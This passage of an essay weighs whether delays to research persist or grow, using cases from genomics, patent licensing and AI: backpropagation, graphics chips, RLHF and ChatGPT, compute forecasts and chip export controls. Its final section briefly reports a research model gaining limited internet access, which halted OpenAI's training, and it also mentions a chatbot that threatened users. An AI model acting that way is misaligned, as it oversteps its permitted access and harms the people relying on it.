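Scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene between 2001 and 2009, but 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Some of this difference existed from the start, because the public project had prioritized genes of known medical value. After allowing for this, Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced research and the development of genetic tests by 20–30%.

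Williams compared Celera's genes with one another to find out whether the loss was permanent. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict the year in which the project sequenced it, so the main difference between the groups was that the 2003 genes spent one more year under Celera's control.

Once both groups were free, they attracted similar numbers of new papers each year. But scientists remained less likely to have linked a gene in the second group to a disease or other trait. Williams compared the first group in each year with the second group a year later, and found no statistically significant difference. So research on the second group seems to have returned to its normal pace without making up the lost year, which is a delay ratio of about 1.

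The evidence for exactly 1 is not strong. The two groups differed only modestly, so the test could have missed a delay that shrank or grew a little. Six years is also a short time to see a delay grow. And academics could use Celera's data freely for non-commercial research, so researchers were not entirely without access during the year in question.

Genetics as a whole was not necessarily delayed by a year, because scientists who avoided a Celera gene could study another one. After Celera began competing with the public project, the project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought Celera was the reason. The company may have slowed research on its own 1,682 genes while bringing forward research on the other 26,000.

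### Opening Bell's patents

If losing access causes a delay, gaining access early should speed up progress. In January 1956 the Bell System, AT&T's telephone business, settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free to almost any company that asked. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all American patents in force. Licences had previously cost 1–6% of a product's net price.

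Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched 4,533 of Bell's patents with about 70,000 from other companies that had the same publication year, class and number of earlier citations. Over five years, the agreement led other companies to cite Bell's patents 17% more often. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% among large, old companies.

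The extra citations began in 1955, after Bell had offered to license its patents, and ended around 1960, when the average patent in this group expired. But the fields these patents belonged to seem to have stayed ahead of similar fields. New patents in them rose by 25% relative to similar fields in the first five years, and continued to rise afterwards. The published version (Watzinger et al., 2020) also describes the increase in innovation as lasting.

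If patenting in a field grows by 5% a year, having 25% more patents amounts to a lead of about four and a half years. Bell's patents had an average of seven and a half years left, so the lead may have been no longer than the early access that produced it. The lead might have lengthened later, as the number of patents kept rising. But Bell's patents were concentrated in fields such as electronics, where patenting might have grown faster anyway.

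Free licences had no such effect in telecommunications, which accounted for 42% of the patents. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use the patents but had hardly anyone to sell to. Making the patents free a few years later would probably have made little difference in this industry.

Companies had gained access to the transistor before the settlement. In 1952 AT&T began to license its transistor patents on standard terms and held symposia to teach engineers from other companies about the technology. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found that the transistor then spread much faster and influenced other technologies much more, which they credit to both the licences and the symposia. They found that a later cut in royalties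 brought no further increase. The transistor therefore became available in practice to many companies outside Bell around 1952, more than four years after its invention.

In an earlier version of the study, Nagler and colleagues suggest that licensing helped start a feedback loop in which better transistors led to new uses, which in turn led to better transistors. If such a loop started late, each later step would be delayed by the same amount, unless outside conditions had changed in the meantime.

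Government pressure on Bell is one condition that could have changed. The government had filed the antitrust suit in January 1949, mainly over Bell's control of telephone equipment. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who thought the suit had allowed independent semiconductor companies to get started. The suit may therefore have created a limited period in which other companies could easily take up a Bell invention. A transistor invented ten years late, in 1957, would have missed the free licences, which covered only patents issued before the settlement.

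But the settlement also required Bell to license its later patents at reasonable royalties and barred it from every business except telecommunications, so other companies could still have made and sold the delayed transistor. Paying royalties would probably not have held them back much, since the later royalty cut had so little effect. Losing the symposia might have held them back more, though Bell could have chosen to hold them anyway.

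## Delays within AI research

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a neural network that learned to tell simple patterns apart. Its learning rule adjusted only one layer of numbers. Networks with several layers could do far more in principle, but nobody had a practical way to train them, because it was hard to tell how much each number in the early layers had contributed to a mistake.

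### Backpropagation before fast chips

Backpropagation, which nearly all of today's AI uses, solves this problem by working backwards from the mistake. Take a network with one adjustable number in each of two layers. It multiplies an input *x* by *w*₁ to get *h*, then multiplies *h* by *w*₂ to get its answer *y*. If *e* measures the error, calculus gives

d*e*/d*w*₂ = (d*e*/d*y*) × *h*

d*e*/d*w*₁ = (d*e*/d*y*) × *w*₂ × *x*

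Both lines contain d*e*/d*y*, so the computer calculates it once and passes it back. In a larger network, a single backward pass shows how the error would respond to a change in any of the numbers, and it takes about as much calculation as running the network forwards twice. Changing one number at a time and rerunning the network would have taken far longer. For AlexNet, which had 60 million numbers, it would have required about 20 million times as much calculation as one forward and one backward pass.

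Backpropagation was therefore probably a gate for deep learning, but several people found it. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the general method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed a similar method for fitting models to data in his 1974 Harvard thesis, and applied it to neural networks in 1982. Yann LeCun in Paris and David Parker in the United States each described a version in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. By then the replacement time was about a year at most. Hardly anyone who could have used the earlier discoveries noticed them, as with Cavendish's work on electricity.

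If nobody had found backpropagation until 1996, researchers would have had 16 years to work with it before 2012, when AlexNet won, instead of the 26 they had after 1986. They used some of those 26 years well. By 1989, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had trained a network to read handwritten digits from American mail, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. AlexNet had the same general design as those networks, with about a thousand times as many adjustable numbers.

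AlexNet, the larger version, was held back mostly by a lack of data and cheap computing power. The fastest supercomputer of 1996 would have needed about two weeks at full speed to train AlexNet, and nobody would have made such a machine available for classifying photographs. The 1.2 million labelled photographs came from ImageNet, which researchers collected from the web and released in 2009. Neither the photographs nor the computer chips depended on backpropagation.

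A field that started in 1996 would have had 16 years to repeat the work on digit recognition, which took about three years, and to learn how to train deeper networks, which people mostly worked out after 2005. It might have produced AlexNet on time, or perhaps three years late, a delay ratio of at most 0.3. The main reason to expect any delay is that few people kept working on neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s, and several of them had started in the 1980s. With a later start, there might have been fewer teachers and students when the fast chips arrived.

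### Chips made for games

AlexNet's designers trained it on two graphics chips. Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, which repeat the same simple calculation for millions of points on a screen, and neural networks happen to need much the same kind of computation. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. On this account, neural networks fared poorly in the 1980s because ordinary processors did one calculation after another, and succeeded two decades later because graphics chips could do many at once.

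If games had never created a market for graphics chips, AI would have had two other routes. One was to use large numbers of ordinary processors. In 2012, Google researchers trained a network with a billion adjustable numbers on 1,000 machines, and it learned to recognise cats. A year later, a Stanford group trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics chips. The chips made the work much cheaper, but a rich company could already do it without them.

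The other route was to design chips for neural networks. Intel and Bell Labs both made some around 1990, but few people wanted them, and ordinary processors were improving so fast that a specialised chip soon lost its advantage. But once neural networks were useful, Google designed its own AI chip, starting in 2013 and running it in data centres by 2015. Hooker puts the usual development time at two to three years and the cost at $30–80 million, a small sum for a large technology company.

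Specialised chips would therefore probably have come anyway, but somebody first had to show that they were worth building. Without graphics chips, a company with thousands of processors would have had to show this, rather than two students and their supervisor in Toronto. If that had taken a few years and the chips two or three more, AI might have come three to six years late. This is a guess for a world with no graphics chips at all. If graphics chips had instead come ten years late, the delay could hardly have been longer, because people could still have used thousands of ordinary processors and then specialised chips.

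The games market also helped reduce the effect of delays in AI research. It grew independently of AI research, so researchers who started later would have had better chips.

### Algorithms that need large computers

Researchers measure an algorithm's value by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. Until recently, most forecasters treated each method's gain as fixed.

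Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In small networks, the transformer's gain was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. They then extrapolated to larger amounts of compute and estimated a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 compute levels, they estimated that even an early kind of transformer would have a gain of 352.

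Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The transformer and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both increase efficiency more for developers with more compute. The other improvements together multiplied efficiency by only 2.6. These figures are extrapolated from experiments with much smaller networks, the largest of which had 29 million adjustable numbers, so small errors in the measured trend would change the result a good deal.

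Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion from published results. They estimated the transformer's gain at 20–50, partly because the best earlier system for translating English into French needed 23 times as much compute as the basic transformer. They also tested three improvements that work at any scale together on a small model, and measured a combined gain of about 3.5.

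If this is right, a late algorithm and late chips would have had quite different effects. Suppose the transformer had appeared in 2019 instead of 2017. From then on, it would have given developers the same gain at each level of compute as it actually did. They would have lost only what people learned from working with transformers in those two years. But if all chips had come two years late, the gain from the transformer would have come late too, because its size depends on compute. Progress from both chips and the transformer would have been delayed, but only by two years.

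Late chips could also delay the discovery of an algorithm. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory transformers need. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms kept improving at the same pace even though fewer developers were training at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a leading company's "small" experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, more than most researchers could get a few years ago. Davidson and Josephson disagree about whether better algorithms can arrive on time when compute is late, but neither argument implies that the delay grows.

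### Weeks lost without ChatGPT

The best-known dispute about timing within AI research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the model to give answers that the second network scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

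Early in 2023 Christiano defended this work against the charge that it had brought dangerous AI closer. He argued that other people were increasingly certain to develop RLHF as it became more commercially useful, and that cruder methods worked nearly as well in the meantime. He guessed that his own contribution had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. He pointed out that Anthropic was the only other company that had built a comparable training process, and that its people had largely come from OpenAI.

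DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback and described it in September 2022, which is a partial counterexample. But Sparrow's senior author, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on the method with Christiano at OpenAI. Sparrow is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened without the original inventors. The same is true of Hancock's work, because he had a sample of Goodyear's rubber.

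Much of the exchange was about how to estimate such an effect. Christiano noted that GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and many other things had also influenced investment. He thought that if Habryka estimated all their effects as generously as he had estimated ChatGPT's, the total would be far larger than the actual variation in investment. In reply, Habryka estimated total investment at $200–500 billion a year, supposed that about half of this could vary from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to new products. Products therefore accounted for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion was 8–20% of that.

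Christiano then corrected his own objection. When influences are independent, it is their variances that add up, not their sizes. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate influences could each account for $10 billion, because

100 × 10² = 100²

An effect of $10 billion was therefore possible, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2–5%. He thought this would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks in total. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google.

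Their deeper disagreement was about what drives history. Christiano said he gave more weight to fundamentals, such as the quality of the models and chips, and that Habryka gave more weight to accident. Christiano thought ChatGPT closed a gap between what models could do and what the public thought they could do, and that something else would soon have closed it anyway, probably the release of GPT-4, which came fifteen weeks after ChatGPT.

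Dividing the two men's estimates by those fifteen weeks gives a delay ratio of about 0.1–0.3 for Christiano and 0.5–1.1 for Habryka. If the public had stayed unaware for longer, as Habryka might expect, the same estimates would give lower ratios. So even Habryka's higher estimate does not describe a delay that grows much. Both estimates are guesses that neither man could check.

Both sides could cite later events. Within weeks of the first exchange, Microsoft released a chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that the cruder methods were not a real substitute for RLHF. Other commenters blamed poor training data. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, and Habryka raised his estimate of its influence by half.

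A Conjecture post on replaceability from later that year argues that an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others for some time, because few people work at the frontier. For example, players of a text game called AI Dungeon found that models do better when asked to reason step by step, and the idea took a few years to spread beyond a small group. This is good evidence that replacement can take years even in a busy field, but it doesn't show whether the resulting delay grows.

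AI companies' revenue has since become a larger influence than any one product's publicity. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Revenue pays for compute, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. If ChatGPT started this loop, releasing it later would have delayed the whole loop, but only by the same amount of time.

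### When compute grows more slowly

Forecasters have also asked what would happen to AI if compute grew more slowly. They often measure progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives models software tasks and records how long human experts take to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length, in human time, of the tasks it is expected to complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

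Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain this trend with two equations. Write *Y* for the time horizon, *C* for the compute used to train a model, *E* for the compute used in experiments, and *A* for the quality of the algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

In the first equation, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the second, experiments improve the algorithms, and *β* allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* and *λ* are positive constants.

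Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles down once *A*^*β* is growing as fast as *E*^*λ*. From then on, *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues also infer that *F* is a power law, since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. If its exponent is *b*, and both kinds of compute grow at a rate *g*, then

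growth rate of *Y* = *b* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

So the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, and halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's. With their estimates of 0.45 for *b* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, the horizon grows at about 0.9 times the rate of compute.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the relation between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. It levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute, though less so once they allowed for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. They acknowledge that two families are not much evidence, and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

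The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, month-long tasks would come seven years later than the trend implies. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delays would be longer, and even week-long tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

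These large delays come from a lasting fall in the growth rate, which is why the forecast delay is longer for harder tasks and higher reliability. Because the slowdown never ends, there is no fixed number of years of upstream delay to divide the forecast delay by.

Under the same equations, a one-off delay of a year in all of AI's compute would grow only if the slowdown still came on its forecast date. In the forecast, about one or two years' worth of progress takes five or six years after 2028, so a year lost before 2028 would become a delay of roughly three to six years by the time AI can do month-long tasks. But OpenAI pays for chips with revenue and money from investors who expect revenue. If its models had come a year late, its fastest spending would probably have come later too, and so would the slowdown.

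### AI as a research worker

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits experiments. Under this assumption, AI cannot make up for scarce chips by doing the researchers' work. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware.

In an appendix they relax the assumption by adding human labour to the second equation. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year before the slowdown, the appendix's figures imply that research labour would have to grow about 7.5-fold a year to make up for all of it. No company could hire at that rate for long, but the number of AI agents could conceivably grow that fast.

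There is now some evidence on how much AI helps AI research. In 2026 a METR team spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's main result, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. The earlier pace was that of March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

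If progress can double in pace without a matching rise in the growth of compute, the strict proportionality of the 2025 forecast no longer holds. But the size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

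Other findings suggest that human researchers are still hard to replace. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work like this limits the gain from faster coding. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, notes that if the rest of research is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If coding originally took half of researchers' time, output could at most double.

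Task lengths have recently grown faster than the old trend. In a METR update of January 2026, the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was still 196 days, but recent growth was faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on that update, puts it at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Two months earlier, Cotra had expected 24 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and grows at the old doubling time, it will reach a month of work, or about 167 hours, in the spring of 2028. That is about a year ahead of the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used.

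These dates are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about eight months at the old doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady doubling therefore doesn't imply steady progress, which weakens the case for treating *F* as a power law. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that models' abilities are also getting harder to measure as the models reach tasks that take people days.

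The most serious challenge comes from Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its real tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every seven months, either gap amounts to about three years. The lag would be constant if both kinds of horizon grew at the same rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

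The forecast slowdown in compute growth was not due until about 2028, so evidence from 2026 can't confirm or refute it. The rapid revenue growth that Todd describes makes an early shortage of money less likely. AI researchers also run on chips, so if the supply of chips grew more slowly, companies could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments, and progress would still slow down. The assumption that AI labour can't replace compute is probably too strict, and 2033 now looks late for month-long tasks on METR's benchmark. But a prolonged shortage of chips would probably still cause a long delay.

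### Chips that China could not buy

The closest thing to an experiment on scarce chips began in October 2022, when the United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips. The US government banned that too a year later, and has changed the rules several times since.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on H100s for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it leaves out earlier experiments. Still, efficient algorithms clearly made up for much of the shortage, though apparently not all of it. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced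 chips are the problem".

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind. A delay ratio also depends on how late the chips were. Nvidia's H200, for example, went on sale in 2024, and the American government announced about twenty months later, in December 2025, that it would allow sales to China. Dividing the seven-month lag in models by this twenty-month delay in chips gives a ratio of about 0.35.

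That figure does not measure the effect of the controls. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, rented them abroad, smuggled some in and made others at home, so they were not without chips for twenty months. They might also have been behind without any controls. As followers, Chinese developers had an easier task than the leaders, because they could read American papers, copy methods that had already worked and train on the answers of American models. If the whole world had been short of chips, there would have been no leader to learn from, and the delay would probably have been longer.

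The controls are better evidence against a delay that grows quickly. If a shortage of chips made a field fall further behind over time, the gap should have widened steadily after 2022, but it has stayed within about a year. However, the leaders' progress also helps the followers advance, so this shows only that a delay need not grow while somebody else is still moving at full speed.

### Eleven days without training

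On September 20, 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed on October 1, so the upstream delay was eleven days at one company. OpenAI describes the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

The downstream delay is much harder to find. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters (September 2026) reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Because the cause was unrelated to the pause, OpenAI would presumably have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra anyway.

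An eleven-day delay also wouldn't be visible in the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 0.4 points every eleven days. Even if the pause had delayed progress by five times its length, the delay would be 55 days, less than the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

The pause may also have delayed OpenAI's research by less than eleven days. Researchers could still write code, analyse old results and plan new runs, and those who resumed training on October 1 may have had better experiments ready. Other companies kept working throughout. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and set a new record on Epoch's index, so the date of that record did not depend on OpenAI's delay.

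The changes OpenAI made afterwards may matter more than the lost days. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each wider use of a model. OpenAI says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases. If they slow every future model a little, the total delay will keep growing, but because of the new rules rather than the pause. Measuring the effect of the eleven days alone would require comparing OpenAI with a company that adopted the same rules but never paused.
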